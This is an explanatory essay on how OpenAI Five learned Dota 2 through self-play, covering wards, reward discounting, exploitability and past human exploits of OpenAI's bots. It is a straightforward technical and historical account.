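
Berner and colleagues write that an agent may quickly learn never to use a new action because it wastes time in most situations. The agent then stops trying the action in the few situations where it would help. OpenAI reduced this risk by giving the agent a small bonus for unpredictable choices. In tests on early training, a smaller bonus led to too little exploration, and a much larger one made play too random. But the bonus applied to all actions and did not specifically encourage a hero carrying a ward to move towards a useful place.

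Planting a ward also requires a precise location, which the agent chose from a nine-by-nine grid of points centred on the hero. It chose where to walk from a similar grid, and at first one part of the network made both choices. This caused the problem described in the previous section, in which heroes dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be going.

Suppose a hero plants ten wards in a game of 20,000 decisions, half of them moves. Training then has a thousand examples of where to walk for each example of where to put a ward, and the shared output becomes good at choosing where to walk. The network's design may have made matters worse. According to OpenAI, the June 2018 version computed its outputs independently. If this was still true when OpenAI added wards, the output that chose a location had no direct information about whether the agent had decided to walk or to plant a ward.

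After OpenAI split the shared output in two, wards would at first have gone to the same places as before. But only ward placements now trained the copy used for wards, so training on movement could no longer overwhelm it. OpenAI did the same for teleporting. A teleporting hero has to choose a destination, often on the far side of the map, and does so far less often than it chooses a target for a spell.

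OpenAI did not publish a comparison of ward placement before and after the split. Spectators at the August 2018 benchmark still thought the wards were in awkward places. In nadipity's Q&A the following April, a player asked why the agents put four wards on the same spot.

The answer seems to have involved the scripts that bought the wards. The network separately predicted how rich each hero would be at the end of the game compared with its teammates. The scripts used this prediction to decide which heroes should buy shared items such as wards, following the human custom of leaving these purchases to the poorest heroes. The network therefore had some indirect influence over who received wards, but a hero could not decline one or ask for one at a better moment.

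A hero can carry only six items ready for use. Members of the OpenAI team suggested in nadipity's Q&A that the agents placed wards to make room for more valuable items, and that a hero often used up unwanted items as soon as they were delivered. If they were right, placing a ward had an immediate benefit unrelated to vision, and the agent could have learned to get rid of wards efficiently without learning much about where to put them.

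One team member listed warding among the things that were unexpectedly hard for the agents, calling it "way worse than expected". He thought it had been much better at the benchmark eight months earlier, though this is one person's impression and doesn't fit well with what the spectators reported. He also cautioned that the team often couldn't tell whether a skill was hard for the agent or somebody had introduced a bug. But if warding did get worse while the agent as a whole improved enormously, good warding can't have mattered very much to winning in self-play.

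### Waiting for the reward

OpenAI's published reward table had no entry for vision, so even a well-placed ward led to reward only through how the team used what it revealed, and this could take several minutes.

With a discount of γ per step, a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. During the training that led to the June 2018 agent, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. Three minutes of play contain 1,350 steps, so the change raised the weight of a reward three minutes away from about 7 per cent of its full value (0.998¹³⁵⁰) to about 67 per cent (0.9997¹³⁵⁰).

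The table gives the same calculation for other delays. Its last row uses the fourteen-minute horizon from the end of the ten-month training run.

| Discount per step | Value halves in | Reward after 30 seconds | After 3 minutes | After 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 64% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.9997 | about 5 minutes | 93% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.99984 | nearly 10 minutes | 96% | 81% | 65% |

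An observer ward lasts six or seven minutes. At the lowest setting, anything the ward made possible near the end of that time counted for almost nothing when the agent planted it.

Another problem was that the reward often went to a different hero. Suppose a ward allows a teammate to earn 500 gold three minutes later. At 0.006 points for each unit of gold, that is 3 points, or an average of 0.6 for each hero on the team. Early in training, team spirit was 0.3, so the hero who planted the ward would receive 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points. With γ at 0.998, the three-minute delay reduced the value of this reward to about 0.012 points when the ward was planted. Killing one creep was worth about 0.4 points before sharing, and the hero who did it immediately received about 0.3 points, roughly 25 times the value of planting the ward.

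With team spirit at 1 and γ at 0.9997, the same ward is worth 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 to the hero who plants it. A creep is now worth only 0.08 to that hero, because all five share the reward. The ward has become five times as valuable as the creep. (Both calculations leave out the adjustment for how late in the game a reward comes.)

Berner and colleagues found that agents improved fastest in the earliest part of training with no team spirit at all, so using the later settings from the start would have slowed learning. When a hero receives a fifth of each teammate's reward, the total is a very noisy measure of whether its own actions are any good. The best setting rose to about 0.5 as the agents improved. The settings that helped a beginner learn to fight also gave it little reason to plant wards, which suggests that leaving wards out of early training did little harm.

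Wards were also hard to learn because the algorithm did not score an action on its results three minutes later. It relied mainly on the rewards of the next few seconds and on whether the network's estimate of future reward rose or fell. Each later step counted about 5 per cent less than the one before, so a step 2.7 seconds later had only about a third of the weight of the current one. The agent could therefore learn to place a ward only if its estimate of future reward rose almost as soon as the ward was placed. For that to happen, the network first had to learn that teams with a ward in that place tended to do better.

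The fog also limited that estimate, because the network produced it from the same LSTM that chose its actions, using only information available to its own team. Berner and colleagues contrast this with AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. During training, AlphaStar's critic, the part that estimated future reward, had access to the whole game, including information hidden from the part that chose actions. Such a critic can account for a coming ambush that is hidden from the agent, so it gives a less noisy measure of the agent's choices. Berner and colleagues report that this improved AlphaStar's training and call it a promising direction for Dota 2.

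The delay did not make learning impossible. In one experiment, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. It won more games with each increase, up to twelve minutes, although the gains became smaller. They conclude that the algorithm could connect actions with rewards six to twelve minutes later. The experiment measured overall success at winning, so it does not show that the agent learned to connect placing wards with their later benefits.

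The missing reward for vision may not have been decisive either. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its older one-on-one bot to walk in front of its own creeps and slow them down, a trick called creep blocking. A two-against-two agent later learned the trick without that reward. But unlike warding, creep blocking helps quite soon, and much of the benefit goes to the hero who does it.

Vision may also have been less useful to these agents than to people. Much of its value to a human player is in preventing surprise. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, whatever was happening in the game. In nadipity's Q&A, a developer attributed some of its seemingly impossible reactions to its never being surprised. When an enemy jumped out of the fog, the agent could respond as quickly as if it had been watching that enemy approach. If surprise attacks hurt the agents less, each ward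 helped them less, and the reward for placing it was smaller. OpenAI did not test this, but it would help explain how the agents became so strong while warding so poorly.

### Opponents who are learning too

Wards would be hard to learn even against opponents whose behaviour never changed. Self-play made this harder because the opponents received wards at the same time and were also changing their behaviour.

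A ward that would reveal an ambush is useful only if the other team sometimes ambushes. Suppose a team loses 2 points to an unseen ambush, and the time spent planting a ward loses it 0.1. If opponents attempt an ambush 30 per cent of the time, the ward is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 points. As the agents learn to plant wards, ambushes succeed less often and opponents attempt fewer of them. Once the rate of attempts falls below 5 per cent, the ward is no longer worth planting. The agents then plant fewer wards, and ambushes become worthwhile again.

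Sentry wards are worth buying against a team that plants many observer wards or often turns invisible, but are mostly a waste against a team that does neither. What an agent correctly learns about them can therefore become wrong some weeks later in training, as its opponents change. OpenAI played a fifth of its training games against older versions of the agent, which should have slowed this kind of forgetting because some of those versions would still have had the old habits, but these games could not expose the agent to habits that no version had ever had.

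In nadipity's Q&A, one player complained that the agents only reacted to what they saw and did not seem to worry when enemies disappeared. A developer replied that it was hard to compare the agent's play with human reasoning, and that the agent had learned to counter the strategies it developed during its own training. That training may well explain what the player noticed, because the agent learned what a missing enemy means by playing against versions of itself. If those enemies usually reappeared as part of a group of five in the nearest lane, the agent had little reason to learn to guard against more deceptive tactics.

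### Buyback and Divine Rapier

Adding a new option can worsen much more of the agents' play than their use of that option, as happened with two other mechanics. Berner and colleagues saw the agents' ratings drop in both cases but did not publish the size of either drop.

OpenAI at first switched control of buyback, the paid revival of dead heroes, from a script to the network too abruptly. The network used buyback worse than the script had. The bigger problem was that every hero in every training game now misused it, so the agent adapted the rest of its strategy to these strange games. It might, for instance, have become more reluctant to attack after winning a fight, since dead opponents kept coming back at odd moments. Introducing the change gradually avoided this, because most training games remained normal while the network learned.

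The other case was the Divine Rapier, a weapon that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. OpenAI had added it to the original agent without noticing any harm. In Rerun, the agents' ratings and rewards began to fall as they started using it. With the item banned, the ratings continued to rise.

Berner and colleagues think the difference was team spirit, which had already reached 1 when the original agent received the weapon. Rerun still had a lower setting, so it mattered a great deal which hero had the weapon. A single death could move a large amount of future reward from one hero to another, which would make it harder for the network to estimate how much reward to expect. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

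If they are right, the same mechanic can harm an agent that encounters it early in training but not one that encounters it late. Wards depend on teamwork and on estimating distant rewards, so they might also be easier to add once an agent can do both. The comparison is limited, because neither buyback nor the Divine Rapier has much to do with hidden information. OpenAI also reported no similar drop when it introduced wards, though its published change log does not cover the weeks when it added them.

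### The comparison OpenAI did not run

OpenAI published no experiment comparing otherwise identical agents trained with and without wards, or with and without invisibility, so how much these restrictions simplified learning is an inference from how the game and the training method work.

Some evidence suggests that wards and invisibility made learning only modestly harder. In July 2018, OpenAI wrote that it had taught the agents many complex skills since June "simply by integrating new features and randomizations". Rerun is more informative because it played with wards and invisibility from its first game. According to Berner and colleagues, it reached a rating of 210 after 13 days and 232 after 20. After 42 days it stood at 258, above the 254 of the agent that beat OG, so wards and invisibility did not prevent it from becoming extremely strong.

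But a rating does not measure how well an agent uses wards. The original agent warded poorly, as its developers discussed publicly only about a week after it beat the world champions. Rerun could have become strong in the same way, by fighting so well that it rarely needed to know what was in the fog. OpenAI also did not train a second Rerun without wards, so nobody knows whether that version would have needed five weeks or two to reach the same rating.

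A small experiment could have tested whether leaving out wards made learning easier. OpenAI ran such experiments to study the number of heroes, team spirit and several other settings. They lasted about a week and used an eighth of Rerun's batch size, the amount of play behind each adjustment of the network. Four identical runs differed by about 2 rating points, so a large effect would have stood out. OpenAI could have trained one group of agents with wards and another without, then had both play without wards to see how much learning to ward slowed down everything else. It could then have given the second group wards and continued both runs to see whether the late start did any lasting harm.

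A week might have been too short, though. Those small experiments covered only early training, up to ratings of about 175, and agents at that level may be too weak for wards to matter much. Berner and colleagues similarly found it impractical to train from scratch to test features that matter only at high skill. A convincing answer might have required at least two more runs on the scale of Rerun, each taking about two months.

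## Why an agent trained by self-play can be strong and still exploitable

An agent's rating reflects only the opponents it has played. A player who is no better overall can still beat the agent by finding one strategy it cannot counter. Game theorists therefore use a separate measure, exploitability, for how badly an agent would do against an opponent who had found its worst weakness.

### Best response and exploitability

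Dota 2 is a two-sided zero-sum game, since one team's win is the other's loss. To keep the mathematics simple, treat each team as one player and count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Write π for the agent's policy, σ for a strategy its opponents might use, and u(σ, π) for the opponents' average payoff when they play σ against π. A best response to π is the strategy that makes this payoff as large as possible. The exploitability of π is

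max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where v is the value of the game, or what the opponents would get if both sides played perfectly. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on games with hidden information, uses the same definition. If the teams play equally often on each side of the map, neither has a built-in advantage and v is 0. An exploit that wins 80 per cent of games then has a payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.6.

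An agent can have a high average win rate and still be highly exploitable. Suppose opponents have 1,000 strategies to choose from, of which 990 always lose to the agent and 10 always win. Against opponents who choose at random, the agent wins 99 per cent of its games, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. If half the players learn one of the 10 winning strategies and the rest still choose at random, the agent wins only 49.5 per cent. If all of them use a winning strategy, the agent loses every game, although its policy has not changed.

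Tests against a fixed set of opponents have the same problem. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can favour brittle agents that do well by exploiting those opponents' particular flaws.

One drawback of exploitability as a measure is that it ignores how hard the winning strategy is to find. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. For an agent that plays the public, it also matters whether other people can repeat a winning strategy once someone finds it.

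A best response to one agent may also be a poor strategy against other opponents. The ten winning strategies in the example could all lose to an ordinary amateur, so a player who beats a champion-level agent with one of them is not necessarily a champion-level player.

### How self-play can go round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, the only policy that can't be exploited is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock and learns a best response to itself in each round of training. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, yet after 300 rounds the agent is as exploitable as it was at the start.

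Training normally changes a policy in smaller steps, but the policy can still cycle. Suppose the agent plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Against this policy, paper scores an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a game, rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.1, so training makes paper more likely. Once the agent plays paper often enough, scissors becomes the best choice, and later rock does again. The ward and ambush example in the previous section can cycle in the same way.

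*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) explains that hidden information and simultaneous moves cause such cycles, and that simple self-play can end in a policy that is as exploitable as possible. OpenAI worried about a related problem it called strategy collapse. An agent that only has to beat its latest version needs only a few strategies, and may forget how to play against the rest.

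Several methods try to prevent cycling by changing which opponents the agent trains against. In fictitious play, the agent learns a best response to the average of all its earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, this average gradually approaches an equal mix of the three options. Double-oracle methods instead collect best responses, compute the ideal mixture of those collected so far, and train a new best response to that mixture.

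Rudolph and colleagues tested whether these more elaborate methods were necessary. They did 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly: a version of Liar's Dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did no better than PPO (the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five) or two similar algorithms. The researchers suspect that earlier studies had tuned PPO badly, partly by giving it too small a bonus for unpredictable choices.

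We therefore can't assume that OpenAI Five was exploitable just because it learned through PPO and self-play. But the tic-tac-toe and Hex boards had only nine cells, and Rudolph and colleagues do not expect their ranking to hold in every game.

The bonus for unpredictable choices may matter a good deal to how exploitable an agent is. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos to play Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. When they reduced similar incentives too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play then became too predictable and often easy to exploit. OpenAI also lowered its bonus during training, but nobody measured OpenAI Five's exploitability, so we don't know whether it did so too quickly.

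### What a restricted game can hide

Removing a mechanic also removes every opposing strategy that depends on it. If the agent's policy stays fixed, restoring the mechanic can never lower the best-response payoff. The proof is short. Let Σ be the set of strategies available to opponents in the restricted game and Σ′ the larger set in the full game, and let σ* be a best response to π within Σ. Since σ* also belongs to Σ′, opponents in the full game can still play it and receive the same payoff. So

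max over σ in Σ′ of u(σ, π) ≥ u(σ*, π) = max over σ in Σ of u(σ, π)

The increase in exploitability can be as large as the game allows. In rock-paper-scissors without scissors, always playing paper is a perfect policy, with an exploitability of 0. Once scissors is allowed again, the same policy loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

Lisý and Bowling (2016) give a less artificial example in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. One of the poker programs they tested had learned a version of the game with only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Against this program, an exact best response limited to those options won 0.09 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). When opponents could choose from 56 bet sizes, even a rough approximation of a best response won 2.403 big blinds per hand.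 The program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it knew. A gentler way of converting the bets reduced the loss only to 1.981 big blinds per hand.

The proof says nothing about an agent that changes. When OpenAI restored wards, its own agent could use them too, and it went on training for about nine months before the public played against it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an agent that also gets scissors and trains well can return to an exploitability of 0. (Restoring a mechanic can also change the value of the game, but not if both sides get the same options and start on equal terms, in which case it stays at 0.)

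The proof shows that if OpenAI had left the June 2018 agent's policy unchanged and allowed only its opponents to use wards, the best strategy against it would have been at least as good as before. The proof does not show whether the same is true of the 2019 agent and wards, because that agent had a different policy. It does apply to the 100 heroes and the illusion items still missing in 2019, but the public could not use them either, so they cannot explain any of the public's wins.

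### Playing against old versions

OpenAI's main protection against strategy collapse was the fifth of training games that the agent played against its past versions. Berner and colleagues describe how they chose the past opponents. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the probability of choosing it was

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (sum of exp(qⱼ) over all N past versions)

A version whose score was 1 point higher than another's was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to play. Every ten iterations, OpenAI added the current agent to the pool and gave it the highest score in the pool at that time. If a past version beat the current agent, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

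qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N pᵢ), with η = 0.01

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. Suppose the current agent beats version i with probability wᵢ. In any one game against the pool, the chance of choosing that version and beating it is pᵢwᵢ, so its score falls on average by

pᵢwᵢ × η/(N pᵢ) = ηwᵢ/N

The pᵢ cancels, so within a given pool, the average drop in a version's score per game depends only on how often the current agent beats it. In a pool of 100 versions, the score of a version that always loses drops by an average of 0.0001 points per game, and the score of one that wins half its games drops by 0.00005. After 20,000 games against the pool, the stronger version would be 1 point ahead if the pool and the win rates had not changed. The agent therefore played more often against old versions that still gave it trouble than against those it could easily beat.

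Berner and colleagues found that the agent mostly played recent versions of itself while it was improving quickly, and a much wider range of old versions once progress slowed.

Games against past versions can preserve a skill without removing the incentive to specialise. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the current version always plays paper and every past version plays scissors. The agent then meets paper in 80 per cent of games and scissors in 20 per cent. If it always plays scissors, it wins 80 per cent of its games and draws the rest, so it switches to scissors and the cycle continues. The problem is less severe in Dota 2, because an agent can watch its opponents and change its play during the game. It can learn one answer to a five-hero attack and another to split-pushing, and occasional games against old versions help it retain both, as long as old versions used both strategies.

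An agent does not always need to play past versions of itself to become strong. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a two-player strategy game with fog of war by having it play only its current version. During two months on the game's public ladder, it was first in all ten weekly rankings. The agent played these matches with a running average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. Straka and colleagues think averaging helped it keep responses to opponents that the newest version no longer met in training. From the 4,000th iteration on, the averaged agent was ahead of the newest version by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59 per cent of games. They measured win rates but not exploitability.

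### Randomizing the training games

OpenAI also varied the games themselves. Heroes began with small random changes to their level, gold, armour, speed, healing rate and several other attributes. OpenAI drew both teams at random from the hero pool and altered their scripted item choices and the order in which heroes improved their abilities.

Some of this came from experience with OpenAI's older one-on-one bot. According to OpenAI, the bot's first version could beat other bots in March 2017 but became confused against people, and it began to beat them after OpenAI randomized the heroes' attributes. When a test player later kept beating the bot, OpenAI increased the randomization and the player started to lose. This suggests that randomization helped, although the bot may also have improved simply because it had trained for longer.

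With random attributes, the agent could not rely on knowing exactly who would win a fight. Random attributes also led to situations that are rare in a normal game, such as a hero becoming powerful unusually early. Random line-ups prepared the agent for any combination of the heroes in its pool. Random items and abilities prepared it for human opponents who developed their heroes differently from OpenAI's scripts.

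Berner and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the item changes. OpenAI had carefully worked out its standard item sets, so a team with random replacements would probably be weaker. The agent met unusual items in training, but seldom on a team that had chosen them as part of a good plan. A human team might buy an unusual item because its whole strategy depends on it.

None of these measures gave the agent an opponent with a different strategy. If every version tended to seek out fights, changing the heroes' armour would mostly give the agent practice at fighting with different armour.

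Self-play finds new strategies, especially when the first steps towards one already bring some benefit. It is much worse at finding plans that work only when complete. Suppose a plan requires ten unusual choices in a row, each of which the current policy makes one time in ten. The whole plan would happen by chance once in ten billion attempts. The 45,000 years of play before the OG match amount to about half a billion 45-minute games, or a billion attempts with two teams in each game. The plan would probably never have occurred, and even one success among so many games would have had almost no effect on training.

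Suppose that split-pushing loses when a team abandons it halfway but wins when the team keeps avoiding fights for twenty minutes. Human players can choose this strategy before the game begins and stick to it even while they are losing. An agent learning by trial and error mostly abandons the strategy partway and loses, so it makes the necessary choices even less often. Because it plays against itself, it then also gets very little practice defending against a team that split-pushes for the full twenty minutes.

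### Scripts that training could not change

Training adjusts only the network's parameters, so it could not change the hand-written scripts that still controlled OpenAI Five's purchases, ability upgrades and courier in 2019. These scripts also kept roughly the most valuable items ready for use.

If a script made a bad decision in some situation, it would make the same decision after another ten months of training. The network could only learn to work around it. For example, if opponents relied on invisibility, the network could learn to stand closer to its towers, but it could not save up for a different item that revealed invisible heroes. It also could not swap in a cheap item when that would be more useful than an expensive one in a particular fight.

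The enlargement proof also applies to the agent. An agent that has to follow a script can choose only among policies that contain it. Removing the script adds policies without taking any away, so the lowest exploitability the agent could reach would stay the same or fall. Actual training might still go worse, as it did when OpenAI abruptly gave the network control of buyback.

Berner and colleagues thought the agent would probably play better with fewer scripts, but saw no need to remove the rest because it was already superhuman. That made sense if the goal was to beat the world champions, but less sense against opponents with time to study the scripts, because a fixed rule is easy to predict once someone has worked it out. OpenAI did randomize the scripted choices of items and abilities in training, which gave the network practice playing with imperfect choices but would not have taught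 it to make better ones.

### Estimating exploitability when nobody can calculate it

To find an exact best response, a computer has to consider every situation that could arise in the game. For Leduc poker, a tiny card game that researchers use for testing, Timbers and colleagues put the time at 30 millionths of a second. Rudolph and colleagues needed roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games in which a player could face up to 27 million situations. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so an exact best response can't be computed for it, and surely not for Dota 2 either.

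Researchers can still search for a good response to one fixed agent. No strategy they find can win more than the best response would, so its payoff is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. If the strategy wins heavily, the agent is exploitable, but if it fails, the agent may be safe or the search may not have been good enough.

#### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling developed a quick method of this kind for no-limit Texas hold'em, where each player holds two private cards. The method needs the program's strategy, which is the probability that the program would take each action with each hand. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action. For example, if the program makes a large bet that it would rarely make with weak cards, weak hands become less likely.

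The method then compares its own options by looking just one action ahead. It assumes that the program may fold immediately, but that otherwise neither side will bet again. For a bet of size a, the expected payoff is

U(a) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Here f is the probability that the program folds, w is the method's chance of winning if the program doesn't fold, and c is the amount the method must first put in to stay in the hand.

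Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, c is 0, and the method has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Without a bet, its expected payoff is 55 chips. If the method bets 100 chips, the program will fold 40 per cent of the time, mostly with weak hands, so the method's chance of winning falls to 45 per cent when the program stays in. The bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61 chips, so the method bets.

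Lisý and Bowling used the method against four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. With the best settings for each program, it won between 3,302 and 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand immediately would have lost only 750. When the top three programs of 2016 played each other, less than 24 thousandths separated them. The programs in the competition had similar weaknesses, and none was designed to look for those weaknesses in its opponents.

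Act1 was the less exploitable of the two 2016 programs, but it lost to the other, Slumbot, in the competition. A ranking by head-to-head results can therefore differ from a ranking by exploitability.

Because the method looked only one action ahead, it made large bets too early. Against a 2013 program, it won 1,048 thousandths a hand when it could only fold or call, but 619 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round. An exact best response could never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones. The method did much better when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet. It could also miss a weakness entirely. Against the program with four options, it lost 536 thousandths a hand when limited to the same options, although an exact best response would have won 90.

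#### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Local best response relies on a poker-specific rule. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns to beat one fixed agent. Because the fixed agent does not learn, its behaviour becomes part of the environment, and the problem becomes ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. Their method also searches ahead, using the fixed agent's policy to estimate what hidden information that agent might have.

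Liar's Dice and Leduc poker are small enough that an agent's exploitability can be calculated exactly. Against agents trained with a standard algorithm called A2C, the learned opponent found 97 per cent of that exploitability in Liar's Dice and 93 per cent in Leduc poker. These agents were slightly more exploitable than one that chose every action at random. A nearly perfect Leduc player won only 30 per cent of what a best response could have won from the A2C agent, because perfect play protects against losses without taking full advantage of another player's mistakes.

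The results in larger games were mixed. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In chess, their learning opponent beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 steps or later. They suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. If so, its failure is little evidence of how exploitable those versions were.

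In Go, the learned opponent learned to beat AlphaZero however much AlphaZero searched ahead, though more search made the exploit take longer to find. The exploit depended on the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the stones that could not survive and declared AlphaZero the winner, so the weakness was real under the computer's rules but might not matter in a game between people.

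The method also required a lot of computation. Experiments in the larger games used 68 specialised processors for a day. In Leduc poker, the method took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as an exact calculation.

#### Newer methods

Researchers still train opponents in this way when exact calculation is impossible. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used the method on Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers saved versions of Solly at different stages of training and trained new opponents against each. The opponents did well against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, earning about 1 point a round, but found later versions increasingly hard to beat. In this game, at least, more self-play seems to have made the agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* also notes that the opponents could use a small network, because beating one unchanging agent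 is simpler than learning the whole game.

*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) examines what it means when a search for exploits fails. It studies takeover auctions, some small enough to solve exactly. The researchers mixed perfect and random play in different proportions to create policies of known exploitability, then checked how much of that exploitability their trained opponent could detect. On a larger auction, the trained opponent found no exploit. The paper interprets this as exploitability too small for the method to detect, and says that it does not prove perfect play. Nobody yet has a way to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on exploitability in the larger auction.

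An agent can also become less exploitable by searching during play. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon that uses search to compute an approximate equilibrium before each decision. Yu reports that this made the agent robust against an opponent that knew its strategy, although its network alone lost even to a simple search program. OpenAI Five did not search during play and acted directly on its network's output.

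Human experts can also search for exploits. Sokota and colleagues arranged 20 games over three weeks between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. They told him that the agent would not adapt to his play, and they chose a long series partly to give him time to find a weakness. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. In Straka and colleagues' experiment, the player whom the community considers the best of all time won 67 of 256 games against an agent that never changed. Neither player found a reliable exploit. This is better evidence of robustness than an agent's win in a short match, but one expert can try only a few ideas.

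Local best response would have been impractical for OpenAI Five because it tracks a probability for every possible hidden situation. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while five unseen enemy heroes and their wards can be in vastly more positions. OpenAI could instead have frozen the agent and trained a second network solely to beat it, perhaps starting from a copy. If the second network had won consistently, that would have revealed a weakness, and OpenAI could have added the network to the pool of training opponents.

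Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public in April 2019 to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. Human players brought strategies from years of ordinary Dota 2, including some that self-play gave no version of the agent an incentive to try.

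## How players beat the agents in 2017 and 2018

Players beat OpenAI's agents many times before the public test of April 2019. Some used exploits, while others won because the agent had a bad set of heroes or because they were the better team. Only the exploits are direct evidence of exploitability, because a repeatable trick can work for players who would otherwise lose. Players used the clearest exploits against the older one-on-one bot.

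### Three tricks against the one-on-one bot

In these games both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend. According to Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. In OpenAI's published results, the bot won 26 of 27 games against six leading players between 7 and 11 August 2017. That count excludes three games against the previous day's version of the bot, two of which Sumail won. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), announcing the bot on 11 August, describes it as undefeated against many top professionals, which was true of matches but not of single games.

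OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, where visitors played over 1,000 games against it and tried to win any way they could. They found three kinds of tricks that worked.

One method was to lure the bot's creeps out of the lane. The player walked behind the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps appear, got them to give chase, and kept running. New creeps appear every 30 seconds, so by repeating this the player could end up with dozens of them in pursuit across the map. The player's own creeps then faced only the bot and its tower. They slowly wore the tower down, and the player could win without fighting the bot.

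The bot was extremely good at the ordinary version of this game. OpenAI estimated that it could strike the final blow on about 97 of a possible 101 creeps in ten minutes. But it had learned by playing copies of itself, which presumably stayed in the lane to fight and collect gold, and had little reason to run around with a crowd of creeps behind them.

Another trick relied on speed. The player started with an Orb of Venom, which slows whoever the hero hits, and a Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. The bot could not keep up at level 1, so the player got a quick kill and then had to use that lead to get a second. OpenAI had approved a few dozen sets of items for the bot and picked one of them for its matches. The copies it trained against were limited to the same list, which probably did not include this pair of starting items.

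The last trick took much more skill. Shadow Fiend's raze damages everything in a small area at a fixed distance in front of him, so it misses a target that is slightly too near or too far. Several players killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. OpenAI did not explain why the bot failed to avoid them. Perhaps its training opponents seldom tried this, since a hero who misses wastes mana, the energy that spells use, and is left vulnerable.

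It seems fair to call this an exploit, as OpenAI did, though it may look more like good play than a trick. The players who managed it had matchmaking ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, while the bot had just beaten Sumail, rated 8,300, and Arteezy, rated 10,000.

OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won or how often each trick worked, so these results can't give a lower bound on the bot's exploitability. Some tricks failed, including an attempt to distract the bot with a courier.

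### The magic wand

The bot lost only one of those 27 games, to a professional named Pajkatt. He bought a magic wand early. This item gains charges when nearby enemies cast spells, and the player can use the charges to restore health and mana. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight, then healed himself with the wand and another item.

The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with a wand so early. Suppose the bot has 400 health, its opponent has 350, and each loses 40 a second. The bot should win with 50 to spare. If the opponent can suddenly restore 150, the bot dies after ten seconds and the opponent survives with 100. The bot's judgement would have been sound against every opponent it had trained with. (The numbers are invented.)

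OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the approved list so the bot could practise with and against them. Three days later, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting razes from places where its opponent couldn't see it. A wand gains no charge from a spell its owner doesn't see, a rule OpenAI's developers had not known. OpenAI did not say when the bot learned this tactic, but the tactic was much more useful once the bot's training opponents carried wands.

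Self-play could also repair a weakness without anyone changing the list. That Wednesday, the newest version kept losing a lot of health at the start of the game, although it played superbly afterwards. It was luring copies of itself into attacking too eagerly. With more training, the bot learned to counter the lure. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game. It finished combining them twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived to play.

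Training could produce an answer to the lure because the copies found it themselves, but a human had to find the wand and the creep trick first. Smerity's account of "cheese" strategies, surprises that are hard to handle the first time but easy to counter once known, suggests why the copies missed them. A professional team might save such a strategy for a decisive game, but in self-play no game matters more than any other, so Smerity expected these strategies to disappear from the agents' play.

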